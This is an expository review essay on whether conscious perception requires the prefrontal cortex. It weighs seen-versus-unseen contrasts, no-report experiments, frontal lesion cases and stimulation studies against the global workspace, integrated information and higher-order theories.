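# Does Conscious Perception Need the Prefrontal Cortex? The Front-versus-Back Debate and No-Report Experiments

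## What the two sides disagree about

Neuroscientists have long disagreed about the role of the prefrontal cortex (PFC) in conscious perception. The PFC is the part of the frontal lobes in front of the motor areas, and it is involved in planning, working memory and control. Some researchers hold that a person consciously sees something only if the PFC takes part. Others hold that regions at the back of the brain are enough, and that the PFC becomes involved when the person thinks about or reports what they have seen.

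In *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009) tested ten epilepsy patients who had electrodes inside their brains for medical reasons. A word appeared on a screen for 29 milliseconds, just after a meaningless pattern called a mask. On some trials a second mask followed, and the patients missed the word, judging its emotional tone no better than chance. When there was no second mask, they saw the word and judged its tone well.

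For the first 150 to 200 milliseconds, brain activity looked much the same whether the word was seen or missed, moving through visual areas at the back of the brain. After that, the response to missed words died away, while the response to seen words grew and spread. Of the 19 recording sites in the frontal lobe, 6 responded to missed words and 18 to seen ones. Of the 55 sites in the occipital lobe, at the very back of the brain, 22 responded to missed words and 42 to seen ones. The share of responding sites therefore rose more in the frontal lobe, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05), and large parts of the PFC had no electrodes.

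Most people on both sides would grant that the frontal difference in experiments of this kind is real. It could be part of seeing the word itself, or it could come from things the patients could do only with a word they had seen, such as judging its emotional tone.

### What a comparison of seen and unseen can show

Researchers are looking for the neural correlate of consciousness (NCC), the minimal neural mechanisms jointly sufficient for a given conscious experience. The definition includes "minimal" because a whole working brain is trivially sufficient for seeing a word. Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017), in *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front*, distinguish two kinds of NCC. A content-specific NCC underlies one content, such as a face, and should be active whether the person sees, imagines or dreams of a face. The full NCC is the union of all the content-specific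 NCCs. Researchers look for it by comparing states with some experience to states with none, such as dreaming and dreamless sleep.

A background condition, by contrast, enables or modulates consciousness without specifying its content. Blood supply to the cortex is the clearest example. Boly and colleagues also include attention and working memory, to the extent that they make a given content more or less likely to reach consciousness. So if damage to the PFC made faint stimuli slightly harder to see, a defender of the PFC could take that as evidence that the PFC belongs to the NCC, and a critic could reply that it is only a background condition.

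Researchers usually use the contrastive method, in which they present the same stimulus many times, sort the trials into seen and unseen, and compare the brain activity. This removes whatever the two sets of trials share, including the blood supply. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the problems with what remains. A person who sees a near-threshold word may have been more alert just before it appeared, attending more closely, or expecting it. After seeing the word, the person recognises it, may keep it in mind, decides on an answer and presses a key. All of this can differ between seen and unseen trials, so the comparison mixes activity underlying the experience with activity related to its causes and consequences. The report confound occurs when researchers mistake activity caused by judging, remembering or reporting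 a percept for activity underlying the percept.

According to *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word* (Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues, 2026), every stage of processing has correlated with conscious perception in at least one study, and so has activity before the stimulus appears.

Gaillard and colleagues acknowledge that the second mask also degrades the word's processing in visual cortex, so the comparison is also between a good signal and a poor one. Stockart and colleagues note that the field has been moving towards displays that stay physically identical across seen and unseen trials. That removes the difference on the screen but leaves differences in performance. *Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts* (2015) dealt with those by using trials on which people correctly located a target they said they had not seen. Information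 found only for seen targets still appeared in upper parietal and frontal regions from about 270 milliseconds. This is better evidence than a plain seen-versus-unseen map because people answered correctly in both conditions. However, participants were still rating visibility, so the trials also differed in whether people judged the target as seen.

### The workspace theory and its interest in the PFC

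Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) holds that a content is conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once, which gives a reason to expect the late frontal activity and to take it seriously. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) gives a step-by-step account. It is a plan for a joint experiment that proponents of GNWT and of a rival theory both endorsed.

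In global workspace theory, specialised local circuits, many of them in sensory cortex, first analyse the stimulus in parallel and unconsciously. A masked word, for example, may activate traces of its meaning without the person noticing any word at all. If the activity is strong enough and the workspace isn't busy with something else, ignition follows at around 250 milliseconds, a sudden, self-amplifying rise in activity across a network of prefrontal, parietal, temporal and cingulate areas. Neurons with long axons then broadcast the content to other systems, so that the person can name the word, remember it or act on it. Report is only one of many uses of the broadcast content, so a person who sees the word and keeps quiet should show ignition too.

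In *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007) looked for such a threshold by varying the delay between a target and its mask. As the delay increased, visibility followed an S-shaped curve rather than rising steadily. Between 270 and about 400 milliseconds, activity over frontal, parietal and temporal areas followed the same curve and differed between seen and unseen trials. This activity coincided with the brain wave whose later part, the P3b, proponents long took as a signature of ignition.

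Earlier brain scans had suggested the same thing. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2001), in *Cerebral mechanisms of word masking and unconscious repetition priming*, scanned people as they viewed masked and visible words. A few years before, Lumer and colleagues had used binocular rivalry, in which each eye is shown a different image and the person sees one and then the other, although the images don't change. Boly and colleagues, who are critics of the prefrontal view, point out that both studies found frontal and parietal differences while participants were reporting what they saw.

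In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (2025), by Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, proponents of five theories each describe their own. Stanislas Dehaene, one of the founders of GNWT, writes there that "a common error is to equate it with claims about prefrontal areas". The workspace is distributed and redundant, and it includes parietal cortex as well. But he also predicts that any conscious content should have an assembly of neurons in the PFC as well as in related areas, and that the information there should be as detailed as the experience. If someone clearly saw the tilt of a face but their PFC contained no information about the tilt, that would be a serious problem for GNWT in its present form, even if the PFC was active in general.

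One of Dehaene's favourite pieces of evidence is a 2018 experiment from Pieter Roelfsema's laboratory, in which monkeys looked for a faint dot. Visual areas responded strongly to the dot whether or not the monkeys reported it. Prefrontal neurons ignited when the monkeys reported seeing a dot, even on trials where there was none. Dehaene takes this as evidence that prefrontal activity tracks what the monkey experiences, while activity in visual cortex tracks the stimulus. But the monkeys also reported a dot on all of those trials, so the false alarms fit about as well with the view that prefrontal activity reflects the monkey's decision.

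### Two routes to the back of the brain

The two sides disagree about whether the back of the cortex can produce a conscious percept without the PFC. By the front, Boly and colleagues mean all the cortex ahead of the central sulcus, the groove that separates the frontal from the parietal lobe. This includes the PFC, the anterior cingulate and, strictly speaking, the motor areas. By the back, they mean the parietal and occipital lobes and the outer side of the temporal lobe. They leave the insula and the inner temporal lobe out of the comparison. The workspace of GNWT spans both front and back, since it includes parietal and temporal areas as well as the PFC.

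Two theories imply that conscious perception can occur without the prefrontal cortex, for different reasons. One of them, recurrent processing theory, comes from Victor Lamme's experiments on vision. When an image appears, a first wave of signals runs from lower to higher visual areas in about 100 milliseconds. Lamme thinks this wave is unconscious however far it travels. Higher areas then send signals back to lower ones, and he thinks these local loops bind edges, colours and shapes into a unified percept and are sufficient for experience. When the loops extend to frontal regions, the person can also attend to the percept, remember it and report it. Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) would put the start of consciousness at this last stage.

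People shown two arrays of objects in succession often fail to notice that one object has changed, but if a cue between the arrays points to the relevant place, they can identify the object that was replaced. The missed changes alone might suggest that people never saw most of the first array. Lamme infers from the effect of the cue that they experienced it in rich detail and that the second array overwrote the memory. A workspace theorist can accept all these results and say that the detail was preconscious, meaning available to the workspace but not yet in it. Lamme concedes in Mudrik and colleagues that the debate then becomes "almost a matter of taste", because the two camps use different criteria for calling a state conscious.

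Rimsky Robert and colleagues tried to find a case where the theories predict different behaviour. They flashed a word for 12 to 48 milliseconds between masks, which should disrupt the local visual loops, and played a spoken word about a fifth of a second later. When the spoken word was related in meaning ("porcupine" after "hedgehog"), people got better at detecting that there had been a written word and at saying which one, but not at saying whether it was in capitals or where it had appeared. This does not fit well with a theory on which awareness arises as the sensory picture builds up. It fits better if the theory includes recurrent loops among the temporal areas that deal with word meaning. The evidence is also behavioural, so it doesn't show that the PFC was responsible.

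Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) starts from experience rather than from vision, with properties that every experience is supposed to have, such as being unified and definite. According to IIT, a physical system can have these properties only if it has causal power over itself that cannot be reduced to the power of its separate parts. A quantity called phi measures this irreducibility, and IIT identifies consciousness with the causal structure of the set of units with the highest phi. Tononi and his colleagues expect to find that set mainly in posterior cortex, where neurons form dense grids arranged in a hierarchy. They call this region the posterior hot zone and also cite clinical and imaging evidence for it.

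On this view, an experience does not need to be broadcast. Melloni and colleagues describe the anatomical claim as an auxiliary prediction, and the seat of consciousness as primarily, "although possibly not exclusively", posterior. A finding that the PFC contributes to some experiences would therefore count against the proposed location but not against the definition of consciousness. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* that defenders of GNWT could likewise propose a different location for the workspace and keep the idea of broadcasting.

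### The front is not one theory either

Higher-order theories also give the PFC a role, for a reason unrelated to broadcasting. On these theories, to consciously experience a red apple, the brain must represent the apple and also represent, in some way, that it is doing so. Stephen Fleming, who presents these theories in Mudrik and colleagues, points to studies that link prefrontal regions with confidence in one's own perception. A mechanism that tracks the reliability of a percept is one candidate for the higher-order state. Fleming adds that a representation could be widely broadcast and still unconscious, which GNWT rules out.

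Higher-order theories differ on a point that experiments can test. In "rich" versions, the higher-order state determines the whole content of the experience, so the brain area that holds that state should also hold the details of the apple. In "sparse" versions, visual cortex carries the details, and the higher-order state represents only something like how reliable they are. Failure to find the apple's colour in the PFC would count against GNWT and any rich theory that places higher-order states there, but not against a sparse theory.

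### Three questions in place of one

"Does consciousness need the prefrontal cortex?" thus runs together at least three questions, and evidence on one often gets used to answer another.

Researchers can use scans and electrodes to test whether the PFC is active during conscious perception by comparing seen and unseen stimuli, or by presenting only visible ones, without asking participants to judge or report what they see. Any PFC activity they find this way doesn't depend on the report, but it may not be part of the experience, since people may keep thinking about what they see even when nobody asks them to. Failing to find activity doesn't rule it out either. Stockart and colleagues warn that scanners and scalp electrodes can miss effects that are brief or limited to small groups of neurons.

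The two sides disagree about whether the PFC carries the content of conscious perception. Researchers test this by decoding, which means training a classifier to tell from brain activity which stimulus or percept was present. The most useful cases are those in which the percept differs from the stimulus. Dehaene predicts that when an illusion distorts an image, the PFC will hold the image as the person sees it. However, successful decoding shows only that an experimenter can read the information from PFC activity. The information might be there because the PFC helps to constitute the percept, or because visual cortex has already completed the percept and passed it forward for possible use. The preregistered 2025 test by Ferrante and colleagues dealt mainly with whether the PFC carries the content and with the timing of the activity.

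Testing whether the PFC is necessary for experience requires cases where it has been damaged, surgically removed, or disrupted by stimulation; recording its activity is not enough. If experience survived the loss of the whole PFC on both sides, the claim of necessity would be false. Survival after partial damage is weaker evidence, because proponents describe the network as redundant. If experience did disappear, critics could still reply that the PFC is only a background condition, like the blood supply to the cortex, which is necessary for seeing a face but is not part of the NCC. To place the PFC inside the NCC, its defenders would need to show that interfering with it changes what a person experiences, say from one face to another, and not merely whether they experience anything.

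## Experiments that remove the report

To tell whether prefrontal activity comes from seeing something or from reporting it, researchers need to know what a person sees without asking them. Binocular rivalry makes this possible because some eye reflexes follow the image the person currently perceives.

In a 2014 brain-scanning experiment, Stefan Frässle and colleagues relied on two of these reflexes, the eye movements that follow motion and the pupil's response to light. They showed one eye stripes moving left and the other eye stripes moving right, so that people saw the two directions alternately, with brief patchy mixtures in between. As the philosopher Ned Block (2019) explains in *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It*, a person who sees leftward motion follows it slowly with their eyes, which then jerk back to the right, and the pattern reverses for rightward motion.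 The researchers first checked that the eye movements agreed with what people reported by pressing buttons, and then used the reflexes in place of the buttons.

Eye movements don't always match what a person perceives. If one pattern moves horizontally and the other vertically, the eyes move in the average of the two directions, although the person sees only one pattern. But according to *Optokinetic nystagmus reflects perceptual directions in the onset binocular rivalry*, which tested the method in people with Parkinson's disease, the match is close when the patterns move in opposite directions, as they did in Frässle's experiment.

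People in the experiment viewed either real rivalry or a "replay", in which both eyes received the same image and the experimenters switched it to imitate rivalry. In each case they either reported what they saw or simply watched. When people reported, switches during rivalry produced more frontal activity than switches during replay. Most of this extra activity disappeared when they simply watched. *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* describes the drop as near-total. Frässle and colleagues concluded that the frontal activity reflected introspection and responding.

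Zaretskaya and Narinyan (2014), in *Introspection, attention or awareness?*, noted that frontal activity dropped most in the left superior frontal gyrus and the middle frontal gyri on both sides. Earlier rivalry studies had mostly found activity in the right hemisphere, and their results overlapped with these areas only around the right middle frontal gyrus and perhaps the left superior one. Activity did not fall significantly in the right inferior frontal cortex or in the right superior frontal area known from earlier studies. The experiment therefore can't rule out a role for those two areas in conscious perception, though it doesn't show that they kept responding at full strength.

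### What the subtraction can isolate

A year later, in *No-Report Paradigms* (2015), Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Melanie Wilke, Frässle and Victor Lamme argued against relying on reports, which they said had biased the search for the NCC for decades. The report confound is a particular problem for the PFC, which is involved in memory, judgement and planning responses. The PFC would therefore be more active on seen trials even if it contributed nothing to the experience, so the confound may explain the prefrontal ignition in the classic experiments.

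Michel (2017), in *Methodological Artefacts in Consciousness Science*, gives a stricter version of the argument in terms of introspection, and says it shows only that the proposed correlates could be artefacts. To conclude that one is an artefact, Michel wants evidence that the activity is absent when people make no report and that it contributes to introspection. Even then, the conclusion is an inference to the best explanation, because the same activity could in principle serve both introspection and experience.

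The reasoning behind no-report experiments can be written as a subtraction. Let E be the activity underlying the experience, P the processing that follows perception when people have to report, and R whatever part of that processing remains when they don't:

- Report contrast (seen minus unseen) = E + P
- No-report contrast (seen minus unseen) = E + R
- Difference between the two contrasts = P − R

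Activity that appears in the first contrast but not the second should therefore belong to P, while activity in both could belong to E or R. This makes the method better at eliminating candidates for the NCC than at confirming them.

Comparing trials with and without a report can rule out brain activity as part of conscious experience only if the experience is the same in both. If people see less when they have no task, the activity that disappears could have been part of the experience. The measurement also has to be sensitive enough to detect the activity if it is there.

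Frässle's experiment is also harder to interpret because it compared rivalry with replay rather than seen with unseen stimuli. Rivalry and replay give people roughly the same percepts, so subtracting one from the other removes most of E. Phillips and Morales (2020), in *The Fundamental Problem with No-Cognition Paradigms*, argue that this kind of subtraction can help to show what causes a switch but is unsuited to finding the NCC. If the PFC contributed to the experience of leftward motion in the same way during rivalry and replay, the subtraction would cancel that contribution with or without a report. The loss of frontal activity is therefore decent evidence that the affected areas don't start the switches, but much weaker evidence that people can see the stripes without the PFC.

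### Less reporting, less attention

People who have no task may also pay less attention. Zaretskaya and Narinyan see two signs of this in Frässle's results. Activity also fell in several areas outside the frontal lobe, which fits a general drop in attention, and each percept lasted longer under passive viewing when the researchers used pupil size to track perception. *Perceptual Rivalry*, an earlier study of reflexes during rivalry, notes that taking attention away from the images slows the alternation, so less attentive viewers should have longer percepts.

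Duman and colleagues (2022), in *The No-Report Paradigm*, go further and suggest that passive viewers let their minds wander. The middle frontal gyrus helps to redirect attention, and other studies have linked parts of it to thoughts about one's own future. On their reading, without the need to report, this region may have moved from handling perceptual switches to handling switches between the screen and a daydream. The difference between rivalry and replay would then shrink because people were partly conscious of their daydreams instead of the screen. This explanation is possible but unproven, since it doesn't rest on any measurement of mind-wandering in Frässle's participants.

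Both objections weaken the case that the PFC is not needed. If passive viewers had a thinner experience of the stripes, the frontal activity they lost might have been part of that experience. But neither objection is evidence that the PFC is needed, because attention could also raise prefrontal activity that is not part of the experience.

Duman and colleagues found another mismatch in a 2009 monkey experiment by Wilke and others. In that experiment, a red disk sometimes vanished from sight when moving dots appeared around it. Slow electrical rhythms in the pulvinar, a relay deep in the brain, weakened when the disk vanished, but only when the monkeys reported what they saw. Tsuchiya and colleagues had used this as an example of a signal that researchers might wrongly attribute to consciousness. But the monkeys viewed ambiguous displays when they reported and unambiguous ones when they didn't,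 so that difference could also explain the result.

Researchers can reduce the attention problem by giving people or animals a task that doesn't concern the percept. In *A new no-report paradigm* (2020), by Hesse and Tsao, monkeys saw a face with one eye and a taco with the other. Each image had its own small cross, which jumped from corner to corner, and the monkeys followed whichever cross they could see. Their gaze showed which image they perceived, and following the cross kept them engaged. Duman and colleagues accept that this deals with the worry about disengagement. But the recordings came from the temporal lobe, so they don't show what role the PFC plays.

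### The P3b disappears

The best controlled comparisons concern the P3b, the late brain wave long linked to ignition. In experiments published in 2012 and 2014, Michael Pitts and colleagues used inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something visible while attending to something else. Their participants went through three phases:

- In the first phase, they performed a distracting task while an unexpected stimulus also appeared. When the researchers questioned them afterwards, at least half had not noticed it.
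- In the second phase, they did the same distracting task, but because of the questions they now saw the stimulus.
- In the third phase, their task was about the stimulus itself.

Comparing the first two phases should reveal activity related to awareness, and comparing the last two should reveal activity related to the task. The late P3b wave and an increase in fast "gamma" activity appeared robustly only in the second comparison. People could apparently go from missing the stimulus to seeing it without producing a P3b.

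Duman and colleagues object that the last two phases differ in more than the report. The target is different and may have become less striking, and people have been doing the experiment for longer, so it is hard to say exactly what produces the P3b in the third phase. But the case against the P3b as a marker of consciousness rests mostly on the first two phases, which used the same task. For those phases, Duman and colleagues accept that the signals may not be selective to consciousness.

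Cohen, Dembski and colleagues (2024), in *Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing*, compared the same masked faces with and without a report. Pitts was on this team too. Cohen and others had already found, in a 2020 paper, that the P3b vanished without a report. In the 2024 experiment, a face appeared for 8 milliseconds, and a mask appeared 17, 33, 50, 67 or 83 milliseconds after the face's onset. The researchers set the contrast of the faces separately for each person, and the main analysis included 25 people.

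In the report condition, participants said after every trial whether they had seen a face. They saw 1% of the faces at the shortest delay, then 4%, 58%, 89% and 95% as the delay grew. In the no-report condition, the faces didn't matter to the task, and participants pressed a button when a green ring appeared, which happened on 15% of trials. The ring appeared where the faces did and at the same moment in the trial, so participants had to attend to the right place at the right time.

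When people reported on the faces, the P3b was small at the two shortest delays and rose steeply around the middle one, much as visibility did. But it kept rising between the two longest delays, where visibility had nearly levelled off. When people did not report, the P3b was not significantly above zero at any delay. If people saw the faces about as often in both conditions, the P3b belongs to P in the subtraction. The paper acknowledges that this is an assumption, since asking people about each face would have brought the report back.

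This weakens the traditional evidence for GNWT more than the theory itself. GNWT predicts ignition even without a report, so a P3b that depends on the task is a poor signature of it. Cohen and colleagues found another candidate signature, the N2, a negative wave over the front and centre of the scalp between 250 and 290 milliseconds. Without a report, the N2 stayed flat across the two shortest delays, grew over the next two steps and then levelled off. This pattern matched the visibility curve from the report condition and met all four criteria the team had set in advance.

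According to the paper, awareness arises earlier than cognitive theories such as GNWT predict and later than sensory theories predict. The claim about GNWT seems a little strong. The N2 occurs at about the time when ignition is supposed to begin, so proponents of GNWT could argue that it fits their theory. Its position on the scalp doesn't settle whether they are right, because electrical signals spread as they pass through the head, and a wave recorded over the front need not come from the PFC.

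The N2 also poses a problem, because activity that underlies the experience should appear whether or not people report, yet the N2 did not follow visibility when they reported. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the much larger P3b masked it. In an analysis they describe as exploratory, they split 40 participants, including 15 from an initial group, into halves by P3b size and found hints of the expected N2 pattern only in the half with the smaller P3b.

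A result from the same 40 people may be harder for GNWT to explain. Some of its proponents have argued that the brain holds a conscious content steady for a few hundred milliseconds so that other systems can use it. The researchers tested this by training a classifier on brain activity at one moment and applying it to other moments. If it kept working over a long stretch, the pattern had held steady. They found a late, stable pattern when people reported the faces, but not when people made no report. So either seeing a face doesn't require this stability, or people saw the faces less well in the no-report condition than the researchers assumed.

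### Thinking about it anyway

The objections so far concern activity that disappears with the report. Activity that remains raises a different problem, because people can examine an experience without reporting it. By Michel's account, Morten Overgaard and Peter Fazekas argued in a 2016 reply to the case against reports that participants in a no-report experiment may still introspect and monitor what they see. Block also cites them for the possibility that differences in processing before the experience affect the results. In terms of the subtraction, R may be large, and some of what remains may not come after the percept.

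In reply, *No-Report and Report-Based Paradigms Jointly Unravel the NCC* (Tsuchiya, Frässle and colleagues, 2016) defended using both kinds of experiment together. This is reasonable, since researchers need reports to calibrate the reflexes, but it doesn't tell them how to separate E from R. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues, 2025), which Overgaard co-wrote, judges that no-report experiments had not significantly advanced the debate they were meant to help settle, over whether experience goes beyond what people can access and report.

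Block's version of the objection is the "bored monkey" problem. A monkey that spends hours looking at moving stripes, with nothing to do except keep its eyes still, may well start thinking about them. If it thinks "up" when it sees upward motion and "down" when it sees downward motion, its thoughts will correlate with its percepts and produce a systematic difference in the PFC, whereas random daydreams would only add noise. Researchers who decode the percept from a monkey's PFC without any report may therefore be decoding a thought about the percept.

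This objection weakens the case that conscious perception needs the PFC, because the prefrontal activity that remains without a report could come from thinking about the faces rather than seeing them. It does not support the P3b as a marker of conscious perception. If people kept thinking about the faces in the no-report condition and the P3b still vanished, then the P3b depends on something even narrower than thinking about what one sees.

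Block proposes looking for changes in experience that don't prompt different thoughts. His example is a 2015 rivalry experiment by Jan Brascamp and colleagues. Each eye saw its own cloud of moving dots, which changed direction every 300 milliseconds. When the two clouds had different colours, people easily noticed a switch from one eye's image to the other's. When the colours were the same, a switch looked like another change of direction, and people detected switches at a rate indistinguishable from chance.

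To check that rivalry still occurred in the same-colour displays, Brascamp and colleagues ran a separate test in which the two eyes saw different densities of dots. People mostly reported the density shown to one eye rather than a blend. Brain scans showed prefrontal differences for switches between colours but no detectable difference for the inconspicuous switches. Block takes this as some evidence that the PFC is involved when people notice a change, and that the change in experience itself depends on perceptual areas further back.

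Phillips and Morales reply that the experiment didn't stop anyone from thinking. It compared periods that contained a rivalry switch with periods that didn't, and both were full of ordinary changes that looked just like a switch. If the PFC plays a part in consciously seeing each change, it would be active throughout, and the comparison would cancel out that activity. They think the difficulty is general. To match people's thoughts across two conditions, researchers need conditions that people can't tell apart. Those conditions would also look the same, so both sides of the debate would predict the same prefrontal activity in both.

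In a response printed after Phillips and Morales's letter, Block says that they overlook the difference between a change in experience and a noticeable change. The two clouds differ in the direction of every dot, so the person's experience changes when one replaces the other, even if they don't notice the switch. The dots also don't prompt thoughts the way a face does, because they have no obvious label.

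Block has a point, but the brain scans still fall short as evidence. Brascamp and colleagues compared overall levels of activity, which could stay the same while the PFC represented first one cloud and then the other. Testing for that would require decoding which cloud the person sees from activity in the PFC, without subtracting one period from another. Block concedes that scanners may be too coarse to pick up such small differences and that recordings from electrodes on the brain could still favour the prefrontal view. If electrodes did reveal the dominant cloud in the PFC, it would be hard to attribute this to bored thoughts, since people could hardly think differently about the two clouds without noticing that they differed.

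Even a perfect version of Block's experiment would not be neutral between all the theories. Some higher-order theories may hold that a percept becomes conscious only when the person has a later thought about it. On these theories, an experiment that removes all such thoughts would also remove the experience. Block acknowledges this and asks whether to prefer versions of the theory in which the higher-order state occurs at the same time as the percept and merely points to it. Michel notes that David Rosenthal, a leading higher-order theorist, distinguishes the thought that makes a state conscious from deliberate introspection, so a theory like Rosenthal's can accept that introspection is a confound without giving up the higher-order thought.

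## The exchange of 2016 and 2017 over lesions, stimulation and imaging

In 2016, Christof Koch, Marcello Massimini, Melanie Boly and Giulio Tononi argued that the NCC lie mainly in the posterior hot zone, which covers much of the temporal, parietal and occipital cortex. On their view, the frontal activity in the classic experiments had more to do with carrying out tasks than with experience. They returned to the comparison in *Posterior and anterior cortex* (2016). Besides the no-report experiments, they relied on what happens when people lose parts of the cortex, when surgeons stimulate it, and when people dream.

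Boly and colleagues laid out this evidence more fully in 2017. In a companion paper in the same journal, *Should a Few Null Findings Falsify Prefrontal Theories of Conscious Perception?*, Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau answered no. They argued that the null findings come from insensitive methods, and that the PFC matters for the subjective experience of seeing rather than for the objective capacity to do visual tasks.

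Two later papers extend their case. In *Minority Reports*, Michel and Morales deal mainly with reports and brain imaging. In *Conscious Perception and the Prefrontal Cortex*, Michel also responds to the evidence from lesions and stimulation. Michel had earlier accepted that reporting could explain the prefrontal activity, but no longer does.

### People without most of their frontal lobes

The best-known case is Patient A, whom the neurologist Richard Brickner described in 1936 and 1952. Surgeons removed most of both frontal lobes, sparing only area 6, a motor area, and Broca's area, which is important for producing speech. According to Boly and colleagues, A later toured a neurological institute in a party of five that included two distinguished neurologists. Nobody noticed anything unusual until someone pointed it out more than an hour later.

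Patient KM, whom Hebb and Penfield described in 1940, lost nearly all of the PFC on both sides in an operation for epilepsy, and KM's IQ rose afterwards. Boly and colleagues add several other cases. A young man fell on an iron spike that went through both frontal lobes. He later married, raised two children and held a job, and he never complained of perceptual problems. A young woman with massive prefrontal damage on both sides had trouble with planning and similar abilities, but her perception was intact. Some people with damage near the midline of the frontal lobes stop responding to commands, though their eyes still follow the examiner. Those who recover typically say they were conscious all along but had no motivation to respond.

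These cases are strong evidence that people can be conscious without an intact PFC, but Michel doesn't think they count against prefrontal theories. According to GNWT, a patient who reports seeing red must have accessed a representation of red. According to higher-order theories, the patient must be aware of seeing red. In both cases, the mechanism for that access or awareness must still work. Michel concludes that a spontaneous report after a lesion could not be evidence against either theory, even in principle.

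This defends the idea of broadcasting better than it defends the claim about the PFC. If someone who had lost the whole PFC gave a similar report, the theory would still be wrong about the location, but none of these patients quite provides that test. KM's operation removed nearly all of the PFC, and A kept Broca's area, which some definitions include in the PFC. Michel credits Odegaard and colleagues with the point that the brain has redundant mechanisms, so the remaining tissue might take over the functions of the missing tissue, especially when researchers test patients long after the injury.

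Michel also suspects survivorship bias. An injury that destroyed the entire PFC would probably kill most people, and survivors who couldn't perform any task would rarely become case studies. This is plausible for accidents and strokes but less convincing for planned operations, since several patients were well enough to study after very large removals.

Patients might also fail to notice what they have lost. Strokes can leave people blind in half their visual field, and estimates of how many are unaware of it range from 19% to 88%. Michel attributes much of this spread to timing, since a study with a low estimate tested patients a week after the stroke and one with a higher estimate tested them after a day. Prefrontal damage may also weaken the ability to notice such losses, so the young man's lack of complaints is weak evidence about his vision. But it would be surprising if someone lost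 all visual experience and still walked, talked and described things normally. People with blindsight, who can guess correctly about objects in a blind part of their visual field, say they don't see those objects.

### Damage at the back

The obvious comparison would be with people who have lost the posterior cortex on both sides, but such injuries are extremely rare, so Boly and colleagues use patients in a vegetative state, who open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. They cite a 1998 study of 80 people with head injuries, all of whom were still vegetative when doctors scanned them six to eight weeks after the injury. According to *MRI in the Chronic Vegetative State* (1998), 42 were still vegetative a year after the injury and 38 had regained consciousness. The scans had shown damage to the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres, in 41 of the 42 (98%)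 but in only 9 of the 38 (24%). The damage was mostly in the posterior part, which connects the two sides of the posterior cortex.

Boly and colleagues describe this as a 214-fold risk, but 214 is an odds ratio. Of the 50 patients with callosal damage, 41 (82%) stayed in a vegetative state, compared with 1 of the 30 patients without it (about 3%). The risk was therefore about 25 times as high with the damage.

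Boly and colleagues emphasise that frontal damage did not predict who would recover. Damage to the temporal or parietal lobes, which are part of the hot zone, did not predict it either. Damage to the upper brainstem did predict a poor outcome, but both sides regard the brainstem as a background condition for consciousness. The result fits the view that consciousness depends on communication within the posterior cortex, but the study doesn't show that posterior cortex matters more than frontal cortex.

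Smaller posterior lesions can remove particular kinds of experience. Damage to the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the right temporal lobe, leaves people unable to recognise faces. Damage further back can remove the experience of colour, and some of these patients don't realise they have lost it. Boly and colleagues find little evidence of comparable losses after frontal damage. Damage to Broca's area impairs speaking, but people typically still hear speech consciously.

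This contrast is good evidence that posterior areas supply the contents of perception. But a workspace theorist expects the same losses, because the brain can't broadcast a face it can't analyse. Posterior activity would count against GNWT only if it produced the experience while the rest of the workspace was not working.

*A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study consciousness the way we do today* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes a monkey experiment that came close to testing this. Nakamura and Mishkin removed frontal and parietal cortex on one side of the brain and cut off the flow of information from visual cortex to those areas on the other side. The monkeys then behaved as if they were blind, although their visual cortex was intact. This suggests that visual cortex isn't enough on its own, at least for visually guided behaviour. The experiment doesn't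 isolate the PFC, though, because the operation also affected parietal cortex, which belongs to both the workspace and the hot zone.

### Slightly harder to see

Careful testing does reveal some effects of prefrontal damage. In *Causal role of prefrontal cortex in the threshold for access to consciousness* (2009), Del Cul and colleagues showed briefly flashed, masked stimuli to patients with damage to limited parts of the PFC. The patients needed a longer delay between the stimulus and the mask to see the stimulus than healthy participants did, particularly if the damage was at the front of the left PFC. The difference remained when the researchers cued the patients' attention to the right time or place, so a lapse of attention doesn't easily explain it.

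The damage affected what patients said they saw more than how well they did on the task. When they reported seeing a stimulus, they performed about as well as healthy people. The researchers concluded that the PFC contributes causally to conscious perception. Boly and colleagues think the PFC may be only a background condition that modulates the experience, because the threshold rose only slightly and the patients still saw the stimuli under easier conditions.

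The result fits both readings, since partial damage to either a component or a modulator would make faint stimuli harder to see. It counts against the claim that prefrontal damage has no effect on perception. The patients may also have become more reluctant to say they had seen something. This could explain why their reports declined more than their objective performance, but not why that performance fell at all.

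Odegaard, Knight and Lau distinguished experience from task performance. A person can do well on a visual task without much awareness of the stimulus, so if the PFC supports experience in particular, tests of visual ability will underestimate what prefrontal patients have lost. Lau and Passingham had used this distinction in a 2006 scanning experiment, in which people judged whether a masked shape was a square or a diamond and then said how visible it had been. In two conditions, people judged the shape equally well but reported seeing it to different degrees. The only difference in brain activity the researchers found between these conditions was in the dorsolateral PFC, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes.

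In 2010, Rounis and others used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the PFC. People became less likely to call a target visible but were no worse at telling targets apart. Together with the results from Del Cul and colleagues' patients, this gives prefrontal theorists causal evidence as well as correlations.

However, all three experiments measured experience by asking people to judge it. A critic can say that the PFC helps people judge how clearly they saw something, and that the pulses or the injury disturbed this judgement without changing the experience. Matching performance doesn't remove this report confound, though it removes another. Michel and Morales reply that people had to give a rating whether they saw the shape or not, so the act of rating can't explain the difference. That answers the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't rule out that people judge a clear percept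 differently from an unclear one.

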